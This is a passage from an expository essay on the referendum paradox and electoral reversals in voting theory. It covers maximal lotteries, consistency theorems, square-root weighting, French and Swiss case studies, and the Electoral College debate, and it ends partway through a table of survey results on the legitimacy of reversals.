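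Another way around it is to allow chance. Let M(x, y) be the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A *maximal lottery* gives each option x a probability p_x so that, for every option y,

Σ p_x M(x, y) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all options x. This means that no option beats the lottery on average. A theorem of John von Neumann's in game theory guarantees that such a lottery always exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, it wins with certainty. If A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three and C beats A by five, the probabilities are 3/9 for A, 5/9 for B and 1/9 for C.

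Maximal lotteries are consistent because merging two electorates adds their majority margins. If the sum above is at least zero in both electorates, it is at least zero in the merged one. In the nine-voter example, the first electorate chooses A for certain, the second gives each option a one-third chance, and the merged one chooses B for certain. Again, this doesn't violate consistency, because the two parts choose different lotteries.

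Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule that is both consistent and fair to near-identical options. If someone adds a second version of option B, the other options' chances of winning must stay the same, and the two versions must split B's chance in the proportions that a vote between them alone would give. No rule without randomness can meet both conditions. Brandl and Brandt have since extended the proof from fractions of an electorate to finite numbers of voters.

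Brandl and colleagues accept that choosing a US president by lottery would be highly controversial. They think the method is better suited to frequent, low-stakes choices, such as where coworkers should have lunch. The lottery leaves something to chance only when there is a tie or no Condorcet winner, and the evidence they cite suggests that most political elections have a Condorcet winner.

### Rules that ignore how people are grouped

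None of these rules prevents the referendum paradox. With only two options, plurality voting, the Borda count, instant runoff, Kemeny's rule and maximal lotteries all become simple majority rule, so the five-country table is a counterexample to all of them.

Changing the share of votes needed to win doesn't help. Suppose a unit has ten people, and either six or nine of them support A. Majority rule chooses A in both cases, so the unit counts as ten votes for A at the second stage. If five B voters join, representative consistency therefore requires the same overall result in both cases. But A has 6 of the 15 votes in the first case and 9 in the second, so majority rule gives different winners. A similar example rules out any other threshold at which the winner changes, unless a single vote is enough to win.

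*Consistent representative democracy* (Chambers 2008) shows that when people choose among a finite number of options, only *partial priority rules* satisfy representative consistency, treat voters equally and respect unanimous votes. Such a rule fixes in advance which option results whenever people disagree, regardless of how many votes each side has.

With two options, one has priority and wins unless everyone votes for the other. If B has priority in the five-country example, B wins in every country, because each has at least one B voter, and B wins overall. If A has priority, A wins in the first three countries and overall. Regrouping the citizens can't change the overall winner in either case, but with priority A would also win if only one of the fifteen citizens supported it.

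With three options, the rule might choose B whenever some people vote for A and others for C, even if nobody votes for B. Chambers describes such rules as giving each voter a veto over certain options. They protect completely against gerrymandering, but the vetoes make them wholly unsuitable for an ordinary election.

### Rankings make it harder

Mori asks whether units could do better by passing on a whole ranking, with ties allowed, instead of a single choice. He adds three conditions to representative consistency:

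- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
- *Anonymity*: it doesn't matter which person holds which ranking.
- *Neutrality*: the rule treats all options alike.

With four or more options, no rule meets all four conditions. The proof builds on Chambers's theorem by treating each possible ranking as an option. The outcome can then depend only on which rankings people hold, not on how many people hold each one. Mori shows that every such rule breaks one of the other conditions.

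The Borda count shows what goes wrong when units pass on rankings. Mori's version allows ties and gives an option one point for every option it is at least as good as, including itself.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1: X first, Y and Z tied | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Voter 2: all three tied | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Voter 3: Y first, X and Z tied | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 7 |

X and Y tie for first place when all three voters are counted together. Suppose Voters 1 and 2 form a unit instead. Their combined points are 6 for X and 5 each for Y and Z, so the unit ranks X first, with Y and Z tied. If that ranking then counts once for each member, adding Voter 3's points gives 8 for X, 7 for Y and 6 for Z, and X wins alone. The result changes because the grouping counts Voter 2, who had no preference, as a second supporter of X.

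With two or three options, some rules meet Mori's four conditions. One of them puts everyone's first choices at the top, then everyone's favorites among the remaining options, and so on. With four options, this rule fails when three voters rank them WXZY, WYXZ and XWYZ. Counting all three voters together ranks W and X tied for first, with Y and Z tied below them. If the first two voters form a unit, its ranking is W, then X and Y tied, then Z. Combining that ranking with the third voter's puts Y above Z, because the unit's ranking doesn't reflect the first voter's preference for Z over Y.

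With only two options, the surviving rule adopts a preference if everyone shares it and otherwise declares a tie. So if a million people prefer X and one person doesn't care, the result is a tie. Requiring *strong Pareto*, under which X beats Y if at least one person prefers X and nobody prefers Y, avoids this. But then the only rules left give one option priority, so that it wins whenever anyone prefers it. Mori suggests reading this priority as protection of the status quo.

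Dropping one of the other conditions isn't attractive either. Without weak Pareto, a rule could always declare a complete tie. Without anonymity, it could always adopt the ranking of the most senior person present. Without neutrality, it could list all possible rankings in a fixed order of priority and adopt the first one that anybody holds.

Adding information about how strongly people feel, which rankings leave out, makes the problem worse. Mori repeats the analysis with expected-utility preferences, which also cover choices between lotteries. For example, someone who ranks X above Y above Z might prefer Y to an even chance of X or Z. With these preferences, the impossibility begins at three options. If strong Pareto replaces weak Pareto, it holds even without anonymity and neutrality.

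### Add first, decide last

In Mori's Borda example, the problem disappears if the unit passes on its points instead of its ranking. Voters 1 and 2 together report 6, 5 and 5 points. Adding Voter 3's 2, 3 and 2 gives 8, 8 and 7, the same totals as counting all three voters at once.

The same works for any rule if the units report numbers that add up and nobody applies the rule until the end. In the five-country example, each country would report its vote totals instead of its winner, and B would win. It doesn't matter how many tiers there are or where the borders run. Some rules need much more information than others, as the numbers for ten candidates show:

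| Rule | What each unit reports | Numbers for ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Votes for each candidate | 10 |
| Borda count | Points for each candidate | 10 |
| Kemeny's rule, maximal lotteries | Majority margin for each pair | 45 |
| Instant runoff | Number of ballots with each ranking | More than 3.6 million possible rankings |

Scoring rules are easy to administer because a precinct can publish a short list of totals that anyone can add up. McCune and Wilson point out that for instant runoff, a central office needs the full set of ballot counts.

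Mori's impossibility still stands, because his conditions require each unit to report a preference of the same kind as its members' preferences. A list of totals also contains the sizes of the majorities, which a ranking leaves out. But units that report totals only do part of the arithmetic for the pooled count and no longer decide anything, so reporting totals is no use to a federation that wants each state to cast its own vote.

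The totals also need a common scale, and rescaling group totals partway through the count brings the problem back. *Relative utilitarianism* sets each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds them up. Suppose one person rates X, Z and Y at 1, 1/2 and 0, a second is indifferent and rates them all 0, and a third rates them 0, 1/2 and 1. Each option gets a total of 1. But if the first two people form a group, and each is then counted as having the group's ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the totals become 2 for X, 3/2 for Z and 1 for Y. Anyone combining groups' ratings, including to train an AI system, should rescale only the individual ratings, before adding them.

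### Means and medians

Reporting percentages also works, as long as the final stage weights them by the number of voters. *An axiomatic theory of political representation* (Chambers 2005) explains why this works when reporting only the winners doesn't. If a rule for choosing between two options treats voters alike, respects unanimous votes and gives the same result under every grouping, it must either ignore how many votes each option gets or give a different outcome for every possible division of the vote. A finite list of outcomes is too short to match every division, whereas a scale from 0% to 100% has a separate value for each one.

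Proportional representation can provide such a scale, because its outcome is the make-up of a parliament rather than one winning side. District borders have no effect if seats are divided exactly and apportionment is perfect. Picking one voter at random and following that person's choice has the same property, because each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, however many districts there are.

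The ordinary average isn't the only one that works. The geometric mean does too, and so does any average of the form

g⁻¹((g(x_1) + … + g(x_n))/n),

where g is a continuous, increasing function. The formula converts every number to a new scale, takes the ordinary average and converts the result back.

Chambers uses this freedom to construct rules that come as close to majority rule as one likes. For example, suppose g rises in three straight lines, from 0 at x = 0 to 0.49 at x = 0.01, then to 0.5 at x = 0.99, and then to 1 at x = 1. If a vote for A is 1 and a vote for B is 0, each of the first three countries in the five-country example gets 0.993 and the other two get 0. The ordinary average of these five numbers is about 0.6. But the average of their g values is 0.4, which converts back to 0.008, the same result as counting all fifteen citizens together. If the result is the probability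 of choosing A, B is almost certain to win.

The first three countries give A 0.993, and the missing 0.007 reflects the size of their majorities. Rounding 0.993 up to 1 would lose this information and make A win. Chambers admits that such a rule would be hard to use, since a district would need a representative willing to vote for a lottery. He finds that with three or more options, the ordinary average is essentially the only natural choice.

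Medians behave quite differently from means. Suppose nine people in three units rate a proposal from 0 to 100.

| | Ratings | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 10, 60, 70 | 60 | 46.7 |
| Unit 2 | 20, 60, 80 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Unit 3 | 0, 10, 20 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Combining the three unit results | | 60 | 36.7 |
| Combining all nine ratings | | 20 | 36.7 |

The mean of the unit means equals the overall mean because the units have the same size. If the sizes differ, each unit's mean must be weighted by the number of people in the unit. For example, if one unit has one person who gives 100 and another has three people who each give 0, the unweighted average of the two means is 50, but the overall mean is 25.

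Weighting the units can't fix the median in general, because a unit's median doesn't show how far the other ratings are from it. Majority rule between two options is a special case of this problem. If we write votes for A as 1 and votes for B as 0, the median is whatever the majority chose. In the five-country table, the median of the medians is 1, but the overall median is 0.

People often choose medians because one extreme rating can't move them far. Some continuous rules on Chambers's list have a similar advantage, and they also survive every grouping and never move down when ratings go up. One of them picks the number within the range of the ratings that is closest to a fixed target, say 50. The result is 50 for the nine people in the table, however we group them. But it is also 50 if one person gives 49 and a million give 100. A better method is to have each unit report how many people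 gave each rating, add up those counts and then take the ordinary median.

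## Which weights for groups make reversals rarer or smaller?

Reporting vote totals prevents reversals, but many federations want each unit to cast a single bloc vote for whichever side leads there. They can still choose how much each bloc vote counts. The best weights depend partly on whether the aim is fewer reversals or smaller ones.

*Minimizing the threat of a positive majority deficit in two-tier voting systems* (Beisbart and Bovens, 2013) measures the size of a reversal by its *majority deficit*, which is how many more people are in the larger camp than in the camp that gets its way. The deficit is zero when the larger camp wins. In the five-country example it is 9 − 6 = 3, and in the US election of 2000 it was 543,895.

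Suppose two federations each hold 100 votes. The first has 20 reversals, each with a deficit of 50 people, and the second has one, with a deficit of 100,000. The mean majority deficit over all 100 votes is 10 people in the first federation and 1,000 in the second, so the federation with more reversals has the smaller mean deficit.

Beisbart and Bovens therefore find minimizing the mean deficit a more plausible aim than minimizing the number of reversals. Merlin (2013), in *Representation of the Citizens in a Federal Union*, sees a practical advantage in minimizing the number of reversals, because the public knows them from the news and may accept this aim more easily than one based on voting power or welfare.

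### The square-root rule

In *Minimizing the mean majority deficit*, Felsenthal and Machover (1999) looked for the council rule with the smallest mean deficit when every delegate follows the majority in their own unit. Under impartial culture, where every vote is a coin toss, the best weights for large units are proportional to the square root of their populations, so a unit with 100 times the population gets 10 times the weight.

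A bloc vote shows which side leads in a unit but not by how much, so the weight has to estimate that lead. With n independent voters, the leading side's average lead is about √(2n/π), or 0.8√n. That is 8 votes in a unit of 100 people and 80 in a unit of 10,000. If each unit's weight equals its average lead, the weighted total is the best available estimate of the pooled margin. Any rule that sometimes picks the side behind on this estimate has a larger mean deficit.

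Lionel Penrose proposed square-root weights in 1946 to give every citizen of a federation the same chance of casting the deciding vote. Felsenthal and Machover show that minimizing the mean deficit is the same as maximizing the citizens' total voting power, which is a different aim from making their power equal.

The Council of the European Union, where ministers vote for their countries, once had weights roughly like these. Germany had 29 votes and Malta had 3 (Le Breton, Lepelley and colleagues, 2017, *Le mécanisme optimal de vote au sein du conseil des représentants*). Germany has about 200 times Malta's population, so the square-root rule would have given it about 14 times Malta's weight instead of 10. Some researchers petitioned for exact square-root weights, but the rule that took effect in 2014 normally requires support from 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the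 EU's population.

### When people in a unit vote alike

The square-root rule depends heavily on the assumption that voters are independent. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (Kirsch and Langner, 2012) replaces that assumption with models from statistical physics in which voters influence one another.

The earlier argument about leads still applies if votes are correlated within units but not between them, so each unit's weight should be its average lead. If everyone in a unit always agrees, the lead is the unit's whole population, n. If A's share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, as under impartial anonymous culture, the average lead is n/2. In both cases the best weights are proportional to population.

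A slight correlation is enough to get close to this result. Suppose A's underlying support in each unit varies around 50% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The average lead is then about 0.8√(n + n²/2,500), which is 178 votes in a unit of 10,000 people and almost 16,000 in a unit of a million. The larger unit, with 100 times the population, should therefore get about 90 times the weight of the smaller one. The square-root rule would give it only 10 times the weight.

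Real elections look much more like the correlated case. Merlin cites work by Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, who rejected the independence assumption after analyzing about fifty years of US elections. Independent voting would also produce much smaller deficits than the one in 2000. For 100 million independent voters in many equal units, Beisbart and Bovens's formula gives a mean deficit of about 800 people across all elections. About one in five such elections is a reversal, so the average reversal would have a deficit of about 4,000, less than a hundredth of the 2000 deficit. Merlin also considers impartial anonymous culture the more realistic model for deciding how many votes each member of a union should have.

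### Fewer reversals or smaller ones

Minimizing the number of reversals is mathematically harder. In *Fair and Efficient Representation of the Citizens in a Federal Union* (2003), Feix, Lepelley and colleagues simulated a million elections for five states, giving each state a weight equal to its population raised to a power α. When α is 0, all states have equal weight. When α is 1, weights are proportional to population, and when it is very large, the largest state decides alone.

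| Model | Reversals with equal weights | Lowest rate | α at the lowest rate | Largest state decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 21.5% | just under 20% | about 0.45 to 0.65 | 25.5% |
| Impartial anonymous culture | about 19% | about 16% | about 0.9 to 1.3 | about 24% |

The largest state had 10.24 times the population of the smallest in the first row and 3.2 times in the second. In simulations with 20 states, square-root weights also worked best under impartial culture, and proportional weights worked best under impartial anonymous culture. Feix and colleagues conjectured that the same is true for any number of states. Even the best weights prevented only a small fraction of the reversals that equal weights produced.

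The conjecture fails for some federations of three units, as *Referendum paradox in a federal union with unequal populations* shows. Suppose one unit has 69% of a million voters and the other two have 15.5% each. The square roots of these shares are 0.83, 0.39 and 0.39. The large unit can then outvote the other two together, so square-root weights let it decide everything. With equal weights, any two units can outvote the third. Under impartial culture, the two rules compare as follows:

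| Weights | Chance of a reversal | Average deficit when one occurs | Mean deficit over all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 18.0% | 422 people | 76 people |
| Square-root | 18.8% | 359 people | 68 people |

Square-root weights produce more reversals but smaller ones, so making reversals rarer and making them smaller require different rules. When the two small units are the same size, this conflict exists only if the large unit has between 66.7% and 70.7% of the voters. Equal weights are best for both aims below that range, and letting the large unit decide alone is best for both above it.

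### Reversals in French departments

French local elections provide far more cases than national elections do. Each French department had a council with one member per canton, a small electoral district, and voters elected half of the members every three years. Lahrach and Merlin (2010), in *Assessing the probability of the referendum paradox*, examined 93 departments in seven elections from 1985 to 2004, or 651 cases in all.

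The number of reversals depends on how one adds up the votes. Comparing all votes for the left with all votes for the right, Lahrach and Merlin found 68 reversals (10.4%). Treating the far right as a separate camp gave 64 (9.8%), and counting only the votes for winning candidates gave 45 (6.9%). For example, in Bouches-du-Rhône in 1985, the left won 13 of the 23 seats with 43.5% of the vote. The moderate right had 43.3% and the far-right National Front 13.2%, so the result is a reversal only if those two count as one camp.

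All three rates are well below the 16% to 21% the random models predict for many equal units, probably because many departments clearly lean to one side. The reversals usually favored the camp that was doing badly nationwide, because its incumbents held on to seats it would otherwise have lost.

Weighting each canton by its votes would not have prevented the right's win in Vaucluse in 2001. Each canton elected one member regardless of its size, although people cast 20,268 votes in the canton of Pertuis and only 1,529 in Sault. The left led the moderate right by 48.3% to 44.3% across the department but won only four of the 12 cantons, which together had just 35% of all votes. The left lost because it won its cantons with 66% to 72% of the vote, while the right won most of its own much more narrowly.

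Vaucluse is also a doubtful case, because the totals combine first-round votes from four cantons with second-round votes from the other eight, and turnout and the choice of candidates can change between rounds. Neither group of cantons shows a reversal by itself.

### Weights based on welfare

The majority deficit counts everyone equally, even if some people have much more at stake. In 2006 the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson asked instead which rule gives a federation's citizens the highest total expected welfare.

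Le Breton and colleagues set out the proof. Each unit has an expected total gain for its people from a proposal when their delegate votes yes, and an expected total loss when the delegate votes no. If preferences are independent between units, the best rule is a weighted vote that adopts a proposal when the expected gains in the "yes" units exceed the expected losses in the "no" units. If the expected loss is twice the expected gain in every unit, "yes" needs two thirds of the weight instead of half.

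If everyone has the same amount at stake, a unit's weight is again its average lead. Barberà and Jackson estimated these leads for European countries from 11 yes-or-no questions in a 2003 opinion survey. They multiplied each country's average percentage lead by its population. France and the United Kingdom each had about 59 million people, but the average lead was 52.4 points in France and 36.6 in the UK. France got a weight of 31.1 and the UK got 21.8, the same as Spain, which had about 40 million people.

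The survey also directly tests the square-root rule. If voters decided independently, as the rule assumes, percentage leads would shrink as populations grew, and Germany's would be about one fourteenth of Malta's. But the average lead was 53.3 points in Germany and 48.8 in Malta. The resulting weights were almost proportional to population, except for the UK's. The questions covered only defense, security and international relations, so the weights might differ for other subjects.

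Maximizing welfare can also conflict with following local majorities. Suppose a proposal benefits two of a unit's three people by 1 each and harms the third by 3. The delegate votes yes, but the unit's total welfare falls by 1. If every issue divided the unit this way, its best weight would be negative, meaning that its vote should count for the other side. Le Breton and colleagues regard such cases as artificial and set them aside.

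### The winner-take-all dilemma

Units could avoid many reversals by splitting their weight in proportion to their votes. But each unit gains by voting as a bloc, even though all could do better if they all split their weight. The economists Kazuya Kikuchi and Yukio Koriyama call this the *winner-take-all dilemma*.

Three large units of equal size and weight are enough to show the problem. The table gives the average share of a unit's people who get the result they voted for, assuming impartial anonymous culture.

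| Units voting as a bloc | People satisfied in a bloc unit | People satisfied in a splitting unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.5% |
| One | 68.8% | 58.3% |
| Two | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Three | 62.5% | – |

If all three units split their weight, the result always matches the pooled count. One unit can then raise its own figure from 63.5% to 68.8% by switching to a bloc vote, because the other two rarely lean far enough the other way to outvote it. If a second unit also switches, its figure rises from 58.3% to 62.5%. Switching would not change the third unit's figure, because it decides the outcome only when the two blocs disagree, and then even the smallest lead is enough.

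All three units end up with 62.5%, down from 63.5%, and 12.5% of votes are now reversals. No unit can get back to 63.5% by splitting its weight on its own, so they have to change together, as the members of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact have agreed to do.

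## Is a reversal a defect or a legitimate federal choice?

Critics of reversals think a vote should count the same wherever the voter lives, while defenders think states and cantons are partners in a union and are entitled to their own say. The critics have the stronger case when a reversal lets a minority choose a president, but the defenders do when a minority can only block a change to the constitution that holds the union together.

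### The case for counting people

The political scientist George Edwards, who wrote *Why the Electoral College Is Bad for America*, objects that the system violates political equality. Cambridge Blog's *The Flawed Foundations of the Electoral College* (2023) makes the same objection and adds that winner-take-all effectively disenfranchises people who vote for the losing candidate in their state.

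EDSITEment's *A Defense of the Electoral College* replies that votes for the loser win nothing in any election with a single winner, including the 37.6 million cast for Walter Mondale when Ronald Reagan beat him. But in a national count, a losing vote at least reduces the winner's lead. About 4.5 million Californians voted for Trump in 2016, and Clinton still got all of the state's electors.

Kenneth May, who also wrote the first theoretical paper on reversals, gave the argument from equality a mathematical form. In 1952 he proved that with two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. Two of them are anonymity and neutrality, which Mori also used: the rule treats all voters alike and both options alike. The other two are:

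- *Decisiveness*: the rule always gives a definite result, which may be a tie.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if A is tied or winning and a voter moves towards A, A wins.

The proof begins with anonymity, which means that only the vote counts can matter. If A and B have equal counts, neutrality requires a tie, because swapping the options would leave the counts unchanged. If a voter then switches to A, or stops abstaining and votes for A, positive responsiveness makes A the winner, and A still wins if more voters move towards it.

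When all fifteen citizens vote, the unit-first count in the five-country example meets every condition except anonymity. It fails that one because the winner can change when two voters in different units swap units, as in Wodak's example with 55 voters.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny considers anonymity too demanding because it seems to rule out electing anyone by district. Wodak answers that anonymity only rules out letting district results override the total. Districts could keep their own representatives if each representative's vote in parliament were weighted by their margin of victory. In the 55-voter example, Blue won two districts by 11 votes each and lost three by one vote each. Weighted this way, Blue would win in parliament by 22 to 3.

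Wodak also argues that the other common reasons for majority rule support the pooled count. If the aim is to satisfy as many people as possible, it shouldn't matter where they live. If voters are trying to find the right answer, pooling their votes is more reliable, though sometimes only slightly. Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann calculated that if 1,001 voters each have an independent 55% chance of being right, a majority of all the voters would be right 99.9% of the time, and a majority of 11 equal districts 99.5% of the time. They consider the difference minimal, but Wodak replies that a hospital shouldn't choose the less accurate of two tests just because they nearly always agree.

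These two arguments assume that everyone has the same amount at stake, or that there is one right answer, and many elections don't fit either assumption. The argument from equality doesn't depend on either one.

Anyone who prefers a unit-first count must also say which units should decide. In 2012, Barack Obama won the popular vote and the Electoral College, but Mitt Romney won more congressional districts. Anyone who defends counting by state therefore has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't equally support counting by district, which would have made Romney president.

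May's theorem can't settle the dispute, because people who think states matter reject anonymity from the start. The theorem shows which condition they have to give up, and they need a good reason to do so.

### States as parties to a bargain

One possible reason to treat a reversal as legitimate is that states, unlike congressional districts, are political communities with their own governments, and they formed or joined the union as such. James Madison called the result a "compound republic", partly national and partly federal (Center for the Study of Federalism, *The Electoral College Combining Democracy and Federalism*, 2023).

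The political scientist Martin Diamond built his defense of the Electoral College on this idea. *The Electoral College by Dawns Early Light* (2022) calls him one of its great 20th-century defenders. In *The Electoral College and the American Idea of Democracy* (Diamond, 1977), he argued that presidential elections are already democratic because, within each state, everyone has an equal vote and the candidate with the most votes wins. On this view, abolishing the Electoral College would make the election less federal but no more democratic.

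Rakove, in *Beyond Sisyphus*, replies that people vote according to their own interests, preferences and identities, not the good of their state as a whole. These exist in every state, in different proportions. A nurse in Ohio may have more in common politically with a nurse in Oregon than with the farmer next door. *Reimagining the American Union* (2025) goes much further and argues for abolishing state governments.

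Rakove's reply is convincing for presidential elections, because a president governs individuals directly. It is weaker for questions about the states themselves, such as whether to transfer some of their powers to the national government, because each state then has something of its own to lose, whatever its residents disagree about.

The argument is also stronger where the units are distinct peoples, such as nations or language communities. Da Silva (2024), in *Another Democratic Case for Federalism*, argues that more than one people within a state can have a democratic claim to authority. But that is mainly a reason to let each people run its own affairs, not a reason to let a majority of peoples outvote a majority of citizens on shared decisions.

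### Did people agree to the rule?

Defenders of the Electoral College also appeal to consent. Audrey Lynn's *The Continuing Validity of the Electoral College* describes how delegates to the Constitutional Convention of 1787 argued for months about how to choose a president. They repeatedly voted for election by Congress and rejected electors more than once before settling on them as a compromise. No delegate from a large state complained that the plan gave his state too little weight, and the states ratified it.

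Members of Congress who opposed direct election of the president added that people who want to replace a working system should have to prove their case (*Minority View on the Direct Popular Election of the President*, Teaching American History).

The agreement of 1787 is weak evidence of consent today. Women and enslaved people had no say in it, and most states joined later on terms others had set. Americans who object to it need a constitutional amendment to change it, which requires two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states.

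The original bargain didn't include winner-take-all either. Lynn answers that the framers deliberately left states free to choose their electors as they liked. But the same freedom seems to allow states to join the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, which Lynn condemns because members would hand their own people's choice to outsiders.

Still, everyone knew the rules before the 2000 and 2016 elections, and the candidates campaigned under them. That is a good reason to accept that Bush and Trump lawfully became president, but not a reason to keep the rule for the next election.

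### Does winning more states mean broader support?

In *Enlightened Democracy* (2004), the lawyer Tara Ross argues that the Electoral College makes candidates build national coalitions instead of piling up votes in a few places. Lynn similarly thinks the system is meant to produce a president who represents people across the country, and judges it by whether the winner's states contain most of the population.

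That measure counts everyone in a state as a supporter of whoever won it. A candidate who carries a state with 51% of the vote gets credit for the other 49% too.

The rules don't guarantee broad support either. The twelve largest states together have a majority of the electors, so a candidate could win without carrying any of the other 38. Lincoln won in 1860 with few or no votes in most of the slave states.

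A country that wants its president to have broad support can require it directly. In Nigeria, a candidate needs the most votes and at least a quarter of the vote in two thirds of the states. Kenya requires more than half of the national vote and at least a quarter of the vote in more than half of the counties. Both countries hold another round if nobody qualifies. Under these rules, a candidate who loses the national vote can't make up for it by winning more states or counties.

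### Minorities that always lose

A minority that keeps losing is a harder problem for the pooled count. Suppose 60% of a country's people speak one language and 40% another, and everyone votes with their own language group. Majority rule meets all of May's conditions, but the smaller group loses every vote.

Abizadeh (2021) argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that formal equality does not account for the power people gain from belonging to a large group, so genuine equality sometimes requires unequal procedures, including federalism.

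But grouping votes by state helps a minority only if its members live in the right places. If the 40% are spread evenly, they lose in every state. If they are distributed like A's supporters in the five-country example, they win every vote and the 60% always lose. Black Americans are a minority in every US state, so winner-take-all can leave them with no electors in states where most white voters back the other party.

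*When Should the Majority Rule?* distinguishes the Bill of Rights, which protects individuals, from federalism, which protects local majorities from national ones. A minority that isn't a local majority anywhere needs something other than votes counted by state, such as protected rights.

*Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution to the problem* (Stojanović, 2026) proposes a different remedy, frequent referendums under simple majority rule. Everyone belongs to several groups, so someone on the losing side of a vote about language may be on the winning side of a vote about pensions. This is plausible when opinions on different issues cut across group lines. Frequent referendums don't help the 40% in the example above, who face the same majority on every issue.

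### Replacing the majority or adding a second one

The majority of units can replace the majority of voters, as in the Electoral College, or a proposal can need both. The five-country example gives different results under the two rules:

| | Only countries count | Voters and countries must both agree |
|---|---|---|
| A is the proposed change | A passes with 6 of 15 votes | A fails |
| B is the proposed change | B fails with 9 of 15 votes | B fails |

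If only countries count, six people can impose a change on nine. If change requires a majority of both countries and people, the six can block a change but not impose one. This *double majority* rule violates anonymity, and it also violates neutrality because it favors the status quo. That bias is easier to justify for constitutional changes, because people and states make long-term plans that rely on the constitution.

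Wodak's argument is compatible with such a rule. He treats federalism as a possible limit on majority rule and objects only to calling the result another kind of majority rule.

Switzerland requires constitutional amendments to win a majority of both voters and cantons. In November 2020, 50.7% of voters supported an initiative to make Swiss companies liable for human-rights abuses and environmental damage abroad, but it failed because it won only 8.5 of the 23 cantonal votes. In 2013, an article on family policy failed even though 54.3% of voters supported it.

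The rule can also block a proposal that most cantons support. In 2002, a constitutional initiative to restrict asylum won a majority of cantons but failed because it got just under half of the national vote.

The 2020 vote fits poorly with the argument about protecting minorities, because Switzerland's language minorities were mostly on the losing side. Most French-speaking cantons voted yes, as did Italian-speaking Ticino, but opposition in smaller German-speaking cantons decided the result.

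In Australia, a constitutional amendment needs a majority of voters nationally and a majority in at least four of the six states. By Wodak's count, five of 45 referendums won the national vote but did not win enough states. In 1977, a proposal to hold elections for both houses of parliament at the same time won 62% of the national vote but only three states, one short of the four it needed.

A veto can still give a small minority a lot of power. Half the voters in Tasmania, South Australia and Western Australia, about a tenth of the country's voters, could block an amendment that everyone else supported. Blocking a change matters a great deal to people whom the existing law harms.

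The Swiss also disagree about which votes should need a double majority. Their constitution requires one for joining a supranational community such as the European Union. For most other important treaties, opponents can force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures, and a majority of voters is then enough. In 2025 the government proposed the second procedure for its new package of agreements with the EU but left the final choice to parliament.

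Opponents want a double majority because Switzerland would have to keep adopting new EU rules in the areas the agreements cover. A popular initiative, the Compass Initiative, would write the double-majority requirement into the constitution. Those who favor requiring only a majority of voters reply that the package does not amend the constitution or make Switzerland an EU member, and that earlier agreements with the EU did not need a double majority.

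Both sides can cite precedents. In 1992 the Swiss government asked for a double majority to join the European Economic Area, which extends much of the EU's single market to nonmembers. Only 49.7% of voters and 7 of the 23 cantonal votes were in favor.

That result also suggests which side each procedure would help, because support for closer ties was much weaker among cantons than among voters. The appeal to prior consent works best when people choose a rule before they know whom it will help, but in this dispute each side can already guess.

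### Would people have voted differently?

A common defense of reversals is that the popular total means little, because nobody was competing for it. Candidates ignore safe states, and many people there don't bother to vote. Under a national count, both would behave differently.

In *Jumping on the bandwagon and off the Titanic*, Hizen, Kikuchi and colleagues (2024) tested how turnout responds to two-tier rules. They ran eight online sessions, each with 21 Osaka University students. In each election, the students made up one of three groups, and computer programs voted in the other two.

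Students earned 1,000 points if their preferred candidate won. Voting cost a random amount between 0 and 200 points, and students decided beforehand the most they would pay to vote. They faced 18 combinations of group sizes and levels of support, each under winner-take-all and under a proportional rule that split each group's weight.

In one combination, each group had 21 voters, and every student had a 35% chance of preferring candidate A. The table compares average turnout with the theory's prediction for voters who weigh costs and benefits perfectly. The last row gives the vote share A would get at those turnout rates.

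| | Winner-take-all, predicted | Winner-take-all, observed | Proportional, predicted | Proportional, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout of A's supporters | 37% | 18% | 44% | 22% |
| Turnout of B's supporters | 30% | 44% | 33% | 52% |
| A's share of the group's votes | 40% | 18% | 41% | 18% |

Supporters of the weaker side abstained much more often than predicted. In the 13 combinations that had a weaker side, its turnout was significantly below the prediction in 10 under winner-take-all and in 11 under the proportional rule.

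So vote totals can be a poor guide to what people want, as the defense assumes, but splitting the weight didn't solve the problem. In the table, A's share was 18% under both rules. In the other combinations with a weaker side, the two rules' vote shares differed by at most about six points, which is small compared with the effect of being outnumbered but would be enough to change the winner of many real elections.

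The experiment didn't include a pooled count, and one vote matters far more in a group of 7 or 21 people than in a state. The experiment therefore can't show who would have won a national vote in 2000 or 2016. The winner is less certain for 2000, because the popular vote was much closer that year.

The electoral vote comes from the same ballots as the popular totals and is missing the same voters. So even if the popular totals are unreliable, that doesn't make the electoral vote a better measure of support.

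The defense fails almost completely for double-majority referendums. They legally require a national majority, so campaigns have a reason to seek votes everywhere. Voting was also compulsory in all five Australian referendums that won nationally but failed to win a majority of states, so low turnout in safe states can't explain those results.

### Do people accept reversals?

Carey, Helmke and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Electoral Inversions on Democratic Legitimacy*, asked Americans to imagine possible results of the 2020 presidential election. They surveyed 3,395 people through the polling company YouGov and 7,749 supporters of the two main parties through the survey platform Lucid. Each participant read about one result, in which a Democrat or a Republican won the Electoral College and either won or lost the popular vote. Participants rated whether the winner was rightful, legitimate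 and fair. The researchers averaged the answers on a four-point scale.

Losing the popular vote lowered the average rating from about 3.3 to between 2.85 and 3. The effect was very different for the two parties. The table compares each reversal with a win by one point in the popular vote:

| The winner loses the popular vote by | Democrats, YouGov | Democrats, Lucid | Republicans, YouGov | Republicans, Lucid |
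|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −0.87 | −0.49 | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| 3 points | −0.95 | −0.56 | +0.11 | −0.11 |
| 5 points | – | −0.59 | – | −0.10 |

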